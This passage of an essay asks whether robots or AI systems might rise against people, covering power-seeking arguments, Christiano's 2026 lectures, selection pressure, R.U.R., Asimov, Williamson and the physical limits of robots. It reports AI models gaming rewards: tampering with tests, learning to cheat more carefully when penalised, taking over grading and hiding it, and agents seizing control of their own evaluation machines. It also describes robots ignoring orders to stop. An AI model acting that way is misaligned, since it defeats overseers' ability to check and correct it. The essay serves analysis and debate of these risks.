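Christian Tarsney's *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argues that the claim may not predict much, because it is often impossible to say which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know its goal. For example, a robot might have to choose between the keys to a warehouse and the password to a bank account. Which one gives it more power depends on whether it needs parts or money.

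Tarsney argues that this problem matters less for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Such power would include the warehouse, the bank account and almost everything else, so it would serve nearly any goal. The argument is therefore stronger for a machine that might overpower people than for one they can easily stop. This makes it hard to test safely, because good behaviour from a weak system is little evidence of how a strong one with the same goals would behave.

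### Training that rewards success however a system achieves it

We can't tell from these arguments which goals developers will produce. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who warned of an irreversible loss of control, tried to answer that question in November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind those people prefer. He now leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents the three Hinton Lectures he gave in Toronto.

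Christiano began by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He admitted that this would be peculiar, since people write the programs and run them to get what they want. His explanation was that training produces models that aim for high scores. These models increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

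To see how a penalty could have that effect, suppose a model can solve half of its programming tasks honestly, which earns it an average of 0.5 points per task. It can also tamper with the tests, which earns 1 point if nobody notices and loses 1 point if somebody does. Developers notice clumsy tampering 80% of the time and careful tampering 10% of the time.

- Clumsy tampering earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6.
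- Careful tampering earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8.

Training would discourage clumsy tampering but encourage careful tampering, although the developers meant to encourage honesty. They could correct this by raising the penalty above 4 points, or by catching careful tampering more than a quarter of the time. In an interview a week after the first lecture, Christiano said he expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). But he does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

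The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg (2026), reporting on the first lecture, describes how he thinks this could escalate. A system that keeps looking for ways around the rules starts to treat the rules, and then the people who enforce them, as obstacles to its goal. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger thezvi (2026) connects this with instrumental goals. If a task is hard enough, a system's best option may be to take over the grading. If people would object, it may also need to hide what it has done, or gain control of the company so that nobody can undo it.

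The argument depends on what a model learns from being rewarded. It may learn habits, such as running the tests twice or apologising for mistakes, rather than a general aim of scoring well. Such habits would give it little reason to seize the grading system. Even a model that aimed for a high score might not seek anything more. thezvi lists several milder outcomes, including one in which the system gets its reward and loses interest in controlling anything, and another in which people notice in time.

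Christiano's main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation. Christiano and Wiblin's summary says this followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. But the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely, and those are the two motives a rebellion would need most. The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue a score in ways their developers never intended, but much weaker evidence that they would turn on people to protect that score.

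He expects worse because he thinks such systems will soon be much more capable. In the second lecture, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he cited a test of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. A year earlier, AI systems had done fewer than 2% of them acceptably, and he put the current figure at around 40%. He also said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade. If AI speeds up AI research in the same way, each improvement could hasten the next. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view, without quoting a precise forecast, that in four years there could be billions of systems that outperform the best humans at everything and pursue their goals relentlessly. Such persistence would make them much more worrying than programs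 that give up when they meet resistance.

He also says, in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, that learning from human feedback, a technique he helped invent, is very hard to scale and will probably break down at some point. His centre is working on an alternative, and he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%. In the third lecture he argued for slowing down now, while developers improve their security and governments prepare to manage the risk.

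Christiano's estimates have changed quickly. Infobae, citing Gizmodo, says that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In the November interview with Patel, he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. He thought the odds of a takeover would be roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He has no mathematical model behind these numbers and calls any such figure a subjective opinion. The estimates also cover AI takeover by any means, and robots are only one of the advantages he thinks AI systems might have, along with hacking, persuasion and new weapons.

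### Selection among competing systems

Machines might also come to resist people through natural selection, if resisting helps them spread. Dan Hendrycks, the safety researcher whose views on evolution Friederich disputed, makes this case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that companies could drive this selection by copying the systems that serve them best, so the systems would not have to escape or reproduce by themselves.

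Suppose delivery companies in a city run two kinds of software on equal numbers of robots. Robots with the first kind stop whenever a member of the public tells them to, so they complete 5% fewer deliveries than robots with the second kind, which keep going. If the companies divide their fleets between the two each month in proportion to completed deliveries, the second kind will run 74% of the robots after 20 months and 92% after four years. This would happen even if no programmer wanted robots that ignore requests to stop and no robot worked out that stopping would interfere with its goal.

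Competition can make it hard for any one company to hold back. According to BetaKit, Christiano said there would be risks in not using powerful AI systems while other people, companies and countries were using them. A delivery firm that insisted on the more obedient software might lose its customers.

But companies select for more than speed. If stubborn robots ran people over, the firms would face lawsuits and bans, which could easily outweigh a 5% gain in deliveries. Selection would then favour obedience, as it does in dog breeding. This works only for misbehaviour that people can see and trace to its source, however. A system that ignored its instructions when nobody was checking could keep its commercial advantage.

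Even if selection favoured machines that resisted people, those machines would not necessarily cooperate with one another, as an uprising would require. They would be competing for customers, electricity and computing power. A delivery robot of this kind would have as much reason to push a rival robot out of its way as to push past a pedestrian.

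## The case that the uprising is a story about people

Bostrom, Russell and Christiano worry about what machines might do to achieve their goals. Other writers think people who fear a robot uprising are really afraid of other people, such as those they have exploited or those they work for. Several of these writers are playwrights or novelists, and their stories contain arguments about why machines might revolt and how designers could prevent it.

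### What happens in *R.U.R.*

The robots in Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair adapted for the English stage in 1923, are made of flesh. An old physiologist called Rossum discovers a substance that behaves like living matter and tries to make a man from it to prove that God is unnecessary. A younger Rossum, an engineer, sees a business in this and leaves out of his robots everything that doesn't help with work, such as happiness or a wish to play the piano. Harry Domin, the factory's manager, says the best worker is the cheapest, the one with the fewest needs. A robot now costs $150, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and does the work of two and a half people.

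At first the robots seem to want nothing. Sulla, a robot typist, would let the staff cut her open for a visitor. Now and then a robot throws down its work and gnashes its teeth, and the managers treat this as a fault and have the robot destroyed. Dr Gall, the head of research, is giving robots a sense of pain so that they stop breaking their fingers in machinery. Man and Damasio proposed something similar almost a century later.

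Ten years later, people use robots to fight as well as to work. When American workers smashed the robots that had replaced them, people armed the robots against the workers. Governments then bought robot soldiers, which killed more than 700,000 civilians in one occupied territory, apparently on their commander's orders. Human births have stopped. The robots form an organisation at Le Havre, seize weapons and ships, and order robots everywhere to kill all people, spare the factories and go back to work.

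The managers, besieged in Domin's house, argue about the cause. Gall blames himself. He secretly made a few hundred robots more irritable because Helena, Domin's wife, wanted them to have souls. She thought robots could not hate people if they were more human. Domin tells her that "nobody can hate man more than man." Busman, the business manager, points out that Gall altered only one robot in a million. He blames the number of robots, and says customer demand determined how many the factory made. Alquist, the builder, blames the pursuit of profit and progress. Gall also blames Europe for teaching robots to fight.

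Most of these explanations are compatible. Busman's numbers and Europe's military training explain how the robots could win, but not why they would want to. Gall's alteration explains why, at least for robots like Radius, who leads the revolt and says he wants to be master over people. If Busman's ratio is right, there are several hundred million unaltered robots, and most of them presumably kill people because someone has told them to, which is also why they used to sweep streets. A revolt of this kind needs only a few rebels if the other robots will obey them.

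The robots win but cannot last without people. They are sterile, the best of them wear out in about twenty years, and the instructions for making more were in Rossum's manuscript. The managers had meant to trade it for their lives, but Helena had burned both copies that morning, hoping to close the factory. The robots spare only Alquist, because he works with his hands, and he does not know the formula. After a year they have mined a billion tons of coal for descendants they can't have, and eight million of them have died. The play offers some hope through two robots who fall in love, whom Alquist calls Adam and Eve.

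Čapek did not think machines could revolt. In *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*, a 1935 newspaper column, he complained about a Moscow film in which mechanical robots trampled the world. He refused "with outright horror" any responsibility for the idea that rebellion could awaken in cogwheels, and called it a gross overvaluation of mechanics or an insult to life. His own robots could rebel because he had imagined them as another form of life.

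Critics have mostly read the play as a story about people. John Jordan, a technology analyst, notes in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* that "robot" comes from *robota*, the forced labour of serfs, and that the First World War had appalled Čapek. He reads the play as a criticism of mechanisation, in which people and robots become much the same. Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil* goes further. It describes the robots as stand-ins for the working class and attributes later talk of machine uprisings to reading the play too literally. Susan Stepney, writing on robot100.cz, deliberately reads them as actual robots.

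Some parts of the play are still worth reading literally. A company that keeps selling a dangerous product because customers want more of it would be a problem with real robots too, although the irritable workers are easiest to understand as an allegory.

### Asimov's safeguards

Isaac Asimov began writing about robots at about twenty, when stories of robots destroying their creators were already commonplace. He said he soon tired of "this dull hundred-times-told tale", in a recollection that Roger Clarke quotes on his website. He called the fear behind it the Frankenstein complex, after the scientist in Mary Shelley's novel whose creature turns on him.

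Asimov's objection was that engineers expect tools to be dangerous and design them accordingly. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves, he wrote in a passage that Aberystwyth University reproduces, and a robot is simply another artifact. He gave his fictional robots three laws, which he first stated in full in the 1942 story "Runaround":

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm.
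2. It must obey people's orders, except where they conflict with the first law.
3. It must protect itself, except where this conflicts with the first two.

William Stoddard argues in *Perfect Servants* (2006) that the helpful robot of these stories almost entirely replaced the murderous one in science fiction. The laws also address the problem of Russell's coffee robot. Asimov's robot wants to survive, but the laws put obedience first, so it would switch itself off when ordered unless it believed that someone would come to harm once it was off.

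The comparison with knives is less helpful. A hilt protects the hand of anyone who holds the knife, but Asimov's laws protect people only if the robot can recognise harm, predict it and weigh one person's against another's. Many of his plots depend on how hard that is. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury is casually told to fetch selenium from a dangerous place. Because the robot is expensive, its makers have strengthened its third law, which tells it to protect itself, so it circles at the distance where the pull of the order equals the push of the danger. Engineers also know how to put a hilt on a knife, but nobody knows how to make a neural network always follow a law.

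### Williamson's obedient machines

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is about robots that do follow their law. Small black humanoids arrive in an American town and offer their services free. Their inventor built them after a terrible war and told them to serve and obey people and to guard people from harm. They do the housework, and then they stop people from driving, using sharp tools or doing anything else that might hurt them. They count unhappiness as harm, and cure it with drugs or brain surgery. When the inventor tries to destroy the computer that controls them, they operate on his brain too. The main character, Underhill, assures them that he is perfectly happy, and sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

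The trouble is that the machines put safety above everything else. Suppose a man wants to cycle to work, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious injury. If he values the ride at 1 point and the injury at minus 10,000, the risk lowers the ride's value by only 0.1 points, so it is well worth taking. A robot that puts preventing any risk of harm above obeying any order will lock up the bicycle, however much he enjoys riding it. Asimov's first law has the same fault if a robot applies it strictly, because it outranks obedience and forbids the robot to allow harm through inaction.

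The humanoids have no grievance and no wish to rule, but they act together, by force and against people's will, so this is a robot uprising by the definition used here. Williamson's story is therefore hard to dismiss as a displaced fear of rebellious servants. It is closer to Wiener's worry about giving a machine the wrong purpose, and it came out more than a decade before Wiener's *Science* article. To prevent this kind of mistake, Russell proposes a robot that is unsure what people want and lets them correct it.

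### Masters and slaves

Gregory Hampton, a professor at Howard University, thinks stories of robot uprisings have more to do with anxieties over slavery than with robots, and that people work through these anxieties in fantasy films. Eric Molinsky presents Hampton's view in the podcast episode *The Robot Uprising*. In the usual plot, people mistreat robots until the robots ask for their freedom or take it by force.

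*R.U.R.* fits this reading well. When Helena says her town council engaged robots as street-sweepers, Domin corrects her and says it bought them. She has come to the island to liberate them, and the managers find it funny that she wants them to have wages. Wiener, too, compared machines to slaves.

But slaveholders were right to fear revolts. Enslaved people did organise them, most successfully in Haiti, because they had lives, families and freedom to win back. If Hampton is right about where the story comes from, we should be suspicious of the assumption that a robot would resent its work. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejects that assumption. According to Molinsky, she has argued that people should embrace the idea of robots as slaves because she believes robots will never be self-aware. The coffee robot doesn't need to resent anything to disable its off switch, so it could do so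 even if Hampton and Bryson are both right.

Molinsky also cites the journalist Erik Sofge, who worries that having robot servants would change people for the worse, even if the servants were only cars. That danger would not depend on a machine ever rebelling.

### Corporations

In 2017 Elon Musk gave the example of an AI that is built to pick strawberries and keeps improving itself until it decides to cover the world in strawberry fields to produce more of them. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang replied in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) that corporations are already machines that pursue one goal without remorse. He thought technology executives imagined a ruthless superintelligence because they ran their own companies that way, and so had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". In his view, such companies lack insight, the ability to step back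 and ask whether the goal is worth pursuing.

O'Reilly's *Strawberry Fields Forever* answers Musk with a true story about people destroying strawberry fields without any help from machines. As a student, O'Reilly drove through the car parks of Silicon Valley with a friend, who pointed out where his father had once grown strawberries. The father lost the farm when the American government interned him with other Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and a property investor ended up with the land.

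The psychiatrist Scott Alexander attacked Chiang's reasoning in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He agreed that companies and superintelligent machines might resemble each other, since both could pursue a goal while ignoring most of what people value. Facebook's staff, for instance, know that people enjoy seeing friends in person, but the company has little incentive to act on this. Alexander objected that a resemblance to capitalism is not evidence that AI is safe. He wrote that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes from this that engineers will never build such plants.

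He also disputed the history. The modern theory came from Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Silicon Valley became interested later. Wiener's warning is even older, although it used a bottle factory as its example.

Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about capitalism and only using AI to illustrate it. That is a fair reading of most of Chiang's essay, but he did make one direct claim about AI, which a reader quotes under Alexander's essay. Chiang said superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could as easily imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems. By Bostrom's argument, though, the mathematician may not be as harmless as it sounds, because it might also want to stay switched on and to have more computers.

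Charles Stross, another novelist, calls corporations "slow AI". A reader of Slate Star Codex points out that Stross uses the comparison differently, treating the history of corporations as a guide to how AI is likely to develop. This use supports some of the fears about AI, because corporations are a real example of how an organisation can do things that few of its members would choose to do, without malice, simply because those things serve its goal.

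The comparison also leaves out the employees a corporation needs, who can refuse an order, resign or go to the police. If machines did all the work, the corporation would lose that check, though courts could still fine it or close it down.

According to the University of Notre Dame, Chiang kept to his view in a later interview, saying that most fears about technology are best understood as fears of how capitalism will use it.

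### Fear of one another

Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist who studies robots and the people who make them, gives the most general version of the argument. In the University of Cambridge's *We ask the experts*, she says the fear of robots arguably has much more to do with people's fear of each other than with anything in the machines. People see an independent threat in a robot the same way they see faces in clouds. She adds that robots have never risen up.

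That last point is weak, because no robot so far has been in a position to win. Richardson's account of how the fear arises is more interesting. She says that people who make robots are copying human beings, and that some of what they copy comes from their own minds and culture. Her account fits language models even better than the robots she was discussing, because the models' training text includes a century of stories about robot uprisings. Those stories are about people, but training on them could make them partly true of machines.

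She also warns that machines gain power when people imagine them to be more powerful than they are. For example, a hospital manager who trusts the scheduling software over her own judgment will stop overruling it, and its schedule will then determine who works on Christmas Day.

### Whether the origin of a fear matters

The origin of a fear does not settle whether it is justified. *Robots Are Evil* traces Stephen Hawking's 2014 warning about AI to the release of *Transcendence*, a film in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist who turns into a dangerous AI. Even if the film prompted Hawking to write, his warning could still be right. Alexander compares this to Hollywood celebrities campaigning about global warming. The climate is warming even though their industry has behaved badly in other ways.

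The origin does matter to anyone who counts the popularity of the stories as evidence. Suppose someone puts the chance of an uprising at 5%, then notices how many films feature one and raises it to 20%. If people would be 95% likely to tell such stories whether or not the danger was real, the films should leave the estimate where it was:

(0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.05

If this person learns that the stories grew out of slavery or factory work, they should go back to 5%, but they have no reason to drop to zero. The 5% has to be based on something other than the stories, such as how AI systems behave in tests.

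Vividness misleads people in a similar way. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but the event less likely. An uprising in which a scientist secretly alters a few hundred robots and a robot librarian leads the revolt is less likely than an uprising of any kind. *Robots Are Evil* compares mentions of Skynet, the AI in *The Terminator*, to an article on British security that counts on King Arthur waking up to defend the country. The comparison is funny and largely fair to journalists, but the coffee robot's calculation would be the same if nobody had made the film.

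### A roboticist who writes uprisings

Daniel H. Wilson has a doctorate in robotics from Carnegie Mellon University and wrote the bestseller *Robopocalypse*, in which driverless cars turn on their passengers and an AI called Archos tries to wipe out humanity. He looks for what he calls "nightmare fuel". In a 2014 interview with the radio programme Science Friday, written up by The World, he described a real military robot that foraged for plants to use as fuel, and how the press turned it into one that would eat corpses on the battlefield.

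The problems he sees in his own field are far more mundane. He has built robots and, like Asimov, sees them as artifacts. He describes robot safety as consumer product design. A toaster's maker has to think of every way people might kill themselves with it, and a robot is harder to make safe because it moves around by itself.

In *Robots Are Evil*, Wilson also doubts that machines would band together. He says AI systems "do not form a natural class" because different people build them on different principles to solve different problems, and that an AI able to hold a conversation about anything would be "overkill for any problem". Companies have since used conversational AI for many kinds of problems, and thousands of robots could now run copies of one model. Wilson's argument still applies to machines from rival makers, but much less to a fleet that shares a model.

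He is not altogether reassuring. Asked about a machine takeover by GamesRadar+ in *The Robots Are Taking Over!*, he said that machines "have already taken over", meaning that people can no longer survive without their technology. He also thinks science fiction changes the future it predicts, because it inspires and frightens the people who build things. The influence of fiction on the industry still interests other writers. In August 2026 Henry Farrell and Dan Wang wrote an essay on it for the Financial Times, *Does Silicon Valley Dream of Philip K. Dick?*

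### People with obedient machines

Some engineers argue, more practically, that people will use machines against other people long before machines act for themselves. Daniel Wolpert, a Cambridge engineer who studies how the brain controls movement, gives the example of computer viruses in *We ask the experts*. A virus copies itself and does damage, but he says "the real intelligence is the malicious designer". He expects some people to misuse robots in the near future too, though he thinks the benefits will probably outweigh the harm.

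A good deal of evidence supports this version. Armies already kill people with drones, and thieves or spies could hijack a company's robots and use them even if the robots had no motives of their own. LeCun and Zador accept this danger while rejecting the idea of an uprising. An obedient robot could be worse than a human soldier in one respect, since a soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd. In *R.U.R.*, robot infantry fire on a crowd during a rebellion in Madrid, killing or wounding nine thousand people.

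But the claim is that people will misuse robots before robots act against people on their own, and the second danger may still follow. Wolpert thinks it reasonable to worry about a time when robots are more intelligent than people and can design better robots than themselves. The two dangers also call for different precautions. Laws against misuse restrain people who fear prison, but they don't correct a machine that learned the wrong aim in training. Tests might catch that machine, but they wouldn't stop a general whose robots work exactly as he wants.

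Preparing for human wars could also make a machine revolt more dangerous. Governments had armed Čapek's robots and trained them to shoot before the robots revolted. Domin planned to prevent another revolt by building robots of different colours and languages in every country and teaching them to hate one another, though this would have left every country with a robot population that had learned to hate.

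## The case that robot bodies are not up to it

Čapek's robots hate people, seize ships and storm a house. Many engineers find the physical feats harder to believe than the hatred, because the robots they know have trouble crossing a room. If these engineers are right, a robot's motives hardly matter, because it would trip, jam or run out of power before it could overpower anyone.

### Robots that get stuck

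Randall Munroe worked on robots at NASA before he became known for the web comic xkcd. In the 2010s a reader asked him how long humanity would last in a robot apocalypse. He answered in *Robot Apocalypse* that the revolt would end quickly because the robots would all break down or get stuck against walls.

He imagined every existing machine attacking people blindly, with no new technology. In his scenario, laboratory robots charge at the door and fall over. A few get past the rubber threshold, but hours later they are in the bathroom attacking a paper towel dispenser. Factory robots can't chase anyone because they are bolted to the floor. Military drones are more dangerous, but they soon run out of fuel and missiles, and many never get out of their hangars.

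Cars would do more harm. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year at an average of around 30 miles an hour, or 100 billion hours. Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 11 million cars on the road at any moment, which Munroe rounded to ten million. Their drivers could still steer and pull the parking brake, and parked cars would have no way to find people, so he expected many casualties but not enough to decide the outcome. Nuclear weapons worried him most, since computers could give false information to the people who turn the keys, but the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion would also destroy the machines' circuits.

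Part of this argument is out of date, because driverless taxis now find their way around several American cities, although human operators still help remotely when a car encounters something unfamiliar. Munroe's robots also lose partly because he made them attack without a plan. Machines that could plan would presumably wait until the drones were in the air and the doors were open.

In BBC Science Focus' *How can we stop robots rising up against the human race?*, the suggested defence is to control the places where robots recharge, because batteries have improved much less than computers. A robot's endurance is the energy in its battery divided by the power it uses. Suppose a humanoid carries 2 kilowatt-hours and uses 500 watts on average while it walks and lifts things:

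2,000 watt-hours ÷ 500 watts = 4 hours

At a walking pace of 5 km an hour, the robot could go 20 km, or 10 km if it had to come back. It would need 12 kilowatt-hours to keep going for a full day. Good lithium cells store about 250 watt-hours per kilogram, so it would need 48 kg of them, and the motors would use more power to carry that weight.

A robot indoors doesn't need to carry a day's energy, though, because it can recharge. A 2-kilowatt wall socket could refill the smaller battery in about an hour, so four robots in a group of five could work while the fifth charged. To prevent this, people would have to cut the electricity to every building the robots held, which might also cut power to a neighboring hospital. Limited battery life would therefore be much more likely to stop robots from crossing open country than from occupying a warehouse.

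Anders Sandberg, a futurist at the University of Oxford, gave a more general reply to engineers who laugh at the idea. Alphr's *Reality check* quotes him as saying that people who spend their days watching a robot fail to cross a room find it "hard to imagine a robot uprising". He compared them to synthetic biologists who hope their organisms will change the world but consider them perfectly safe, because the ones they have worked with so far have changed nothing.

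Sandberg is right that a clumsy robot in the laboratory is weak evidence about the robots of twenty years later. But he gives no reason in his reply to expect those robots to succeed. Whether they will depends on why today's robots fail, and their legs and hands fail for different reasons.

### Why hands are harder than legs

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus in *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* that robots can now run a half marathon faster than a person but can't tie a shoelace or chop vegetables. Most people see the half marathon as the greater achievement.

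Much of the difference comes from simulation. Developers can put thousands of virtual robots on a virtual staircase and let them fall until the software learns to climb it. What the software learns usually works on a real staircase too, because a foot meets the ground in a fairly simple way and small errors don't matter. The gap between simulation and reality is much wider for hands, which have to deal with objects that slip, bend and squash, and with friction that depends on microscopic features of their surfaces. Goldberg (2025) writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

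Rodney Brooks has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that developers are leaving out the information that makes hands skilful. Dexterity, the skilled handling of objects, depends on touch and force as well as sight. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons register how hard the arm is pulling or pushing.

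Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. Johansson's team then numbs her fingertips and she tries again. She can still see the match, move her fingers normally and feel forces in the rest of her hand, but she fumbles at the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long.

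The companies Figure and Tesla train their humanoids largely on videos of people doing chores. A video of someone cracking an egg shows where the fingers went but not how hard they squeezed. Recordings of remotely controlled robots leave out much the same information, because the operator usually feels little or nothing of what the robot touches.

Brooks also disputes the argument that because enough data solved speech, pictures and language, it will solve the problem of robot hands. In each earlier case, he says, engineers first put the data into a form suited to human senses or language. They split sound into frequency bands, kept neighbouring points of an image together, and divided text into tokens. They could also draw on a long history of technology for recording sounds, pictures and words for other people to understand later. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it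 back.

One of Brooks's readers raised the case of Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from most people's. Without touch, nobody can reach into a bag, recognise several objects they can't see and pull out the right one. Brooks thinks a humanoid meant to replace factory workers has to be able to do that sort of thing.

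A second reader made a better objection, which is that robots might find a substitute for touch. Sceptics used to say that a machine could not master language from text alone, because it had no experience of the things words refer to. Language models did so anyway, and Brooks admits that this surprised him. But those models had an enormous amount of text to learn from, and robots have nothing comparable.

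### The 100,000-year data gap

To show the size of the shortage, Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar answer. If the training text is 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, someone who read 240 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 126 million words a year and need about 87,000 years to finish.

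11 trillion ÷ 126 million ≈ 87,000 years

To learn to act, a robot needs video matched with the commands that moved its motors. In 2025, the largest such collection Goldberg knew of held about one year of data, gathered by many people and robots in less than a year. At that rate, he writes, it would take 100,000 years to collect as much data for a robot as ChatGPT was trained on.

He doesn't mean this as a forecast, and the figure depends heavily on how fast data is collected. If the amount collected doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years of data in the seventeenth year. A fleet of 10,000 robots recording their work around the clock would collect that much in ten years. The recordings would have to vary, however, because robots that made the same weld all day would add little new data.

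Video is another possible source of training data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but researchers can't yet recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional images. He would rather start with robots that are already commercially useful at one task and widen their skills gradually, using conventional engineering wherever learning is unreliable. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years' worth of data in four years as its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. He has a business interest in this approach, just as Brooks, whose company builds wheeled warehouse robots, has an interest in doubting legged robots. Goldberg still expects general-purpose robots eventually.

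Many of his colleagues would put more faith in data. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a May 2025 debate on whether data will solve the field's problems. It quotes a participant who thought robots would probably need both data and engineers' models of the world.

Since then, general AI models have offered a possible way around the gap. OpenAI disbanded its separate robotics team in November 2026 and moved the researchers into its main research group (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). The company said models such as GPT-6 Astra had turned out to apply directly to robots. In an Nvidia study, an AI agent based on Astra succeeded in 74.8% of attempts at handling objects, while the best specialised robot model succeeded in 51%.

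This suggests that a model can apply much of what it has learned from text and pictures to a robot arm. But the test took place entirely in simulation (UA.News, *OpenAI disbands standalone robotics team*), and Goldberg distrusts simulated hands. The result also depended on OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026) reports that direct generation reached only 66.3%, still well ahead of the specialised model.

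Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, notes in Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026) that large language models are slow and run on distant servers, so a robot that uses one needs a constant connection. He therefore still sees a place for small models that run on the robot itself. In an uprising, someone could stop a robot that relies on a distant server by cutting its connection, without going near it, but this would be harder with a robot that runs its own model.

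### What happens when a robot falls

Brooks also advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-sized robot that is walking, because it may fall on them.

The energy released in a fall is the robot's mass times the strength of gravity times the distance its centre of mass drops. For a 70 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.9 m:

70 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 620 joules

A 10 kg sack of potatoes would release about the same energy if it fell from a window a little over 6 m up. If engineers doubled every length of the robot, its volume and mass would be eight times as large, and its centre of mass would also have twice as far to drop:

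560 × 9.8 × 1.8 ≈ 9,900 joules

A robot scaled up to twice the size has eight times the mass and falls twice as far, so its fall releases 16 times as much energy. Brooks says doubling the size multiplies the energy by eight, and warns that thicker legs could push the figure higher. He reasons that a machine with eight times the mass needs eight times the force for the same acceleration. But energy is force times distance, and his figure leaves out the doubled distance of the fall. It is correct for a leg that swings at the same speed as before, because the leg's energy then grows only with its mass.

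By the same calculation, a half-sized copy of the 70 kg robot would weigh under 9 kg and release only about 39 joules. Someone who has stood comfortably beside a child-sized humanoid at a trade fair has therefore learned very little about the adult-sized model.

A falling robot is another danger. It keeps its balance by driving its legs with powerful electric motors. If it falls anyway, its heavy metal legs may still be moving fast and can hit anyone in the way.

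Brooks concludes that authorities won't approve walking robots for work among people until the robots are much safer. In a comment under his essay, someone who appears to work for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, wrote that the company keeps its robots physically apart from workers for now. The commenter called a 24-month plan to end that separation conservative, and Brooks replied that all future timelines are conservative until they turn out not to be.

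Humanoids could still hurt people. A robot that can break a bystander's leg by falling accidentally could also fall on purpose. But falling is a poor way to attack someone, because the victim can step back and the robot may not be able to get up. As long as the robots are kept behind barriers, they would also have to get past those to hurt anyone.

### For and against the human shape

Lemaignan et al. (2026) list claims made for humanoids, including that a human-like form is the most efficient for human jobs in human workplaces and that humanoids can do everything people can. The workplace argument is the stronger of the two. People design doors, stairs and corridors for human bodies, and tool handles for human hands. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* explains that most car plants are old halls laid out for human workers, and that rebuilding one for conventional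 robots often costs more than the robots themselves.

A human shape may also make learning easier. When a person reaches for a cup, a robot with similar arms can copy the movement more or less directly, but a robot with one arm and a suction gripper needs software to work out an equivalent movement. Figure gives this as a reason for training on ordinary human video.

A two-legged robot may collapse when its power fails, whereas a four-wheeled cart stays upright. Wheels also use less energy. A 70 kg cart might need a push of about 14 newtons to keep rolling on a hard floor, so moving it at 1.5 m a second takes roughly 20 watts, not counting its computers. The humanoid in the battery example used 500 watts, although some of that was for lifting.

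Joints are another weakness. Suppose each motor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. The daily chance of at least one failure is then about 4% for a humanoid with 40 motors and 0.4% for a cart with four. A humanoid could keep moving if a finger motor failed, but it would fall if a knee motor did.

Estimates of what a humanoid costs vary widely. The consultancy NEXERY, in a study cited by Centrum.cz, puts a complete system at 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech crowns (very roughly $100,000 to $230,000) and expects about 1.3 million crowns by the end of the decade. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* includes market figures of nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 for $740 million, or about $30,000 each. That $30,000 average probably includes many small or simple models and leaves out much of the cost of installation.

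Brooks expects wheels to prevail over legs. He predicts that within fifteen years there will be plenty of robots with wheels for feet, anywhere from one to three arms, and grippers or suction cups for hands, and that people will still call them humanoids.

### Which shape suits force

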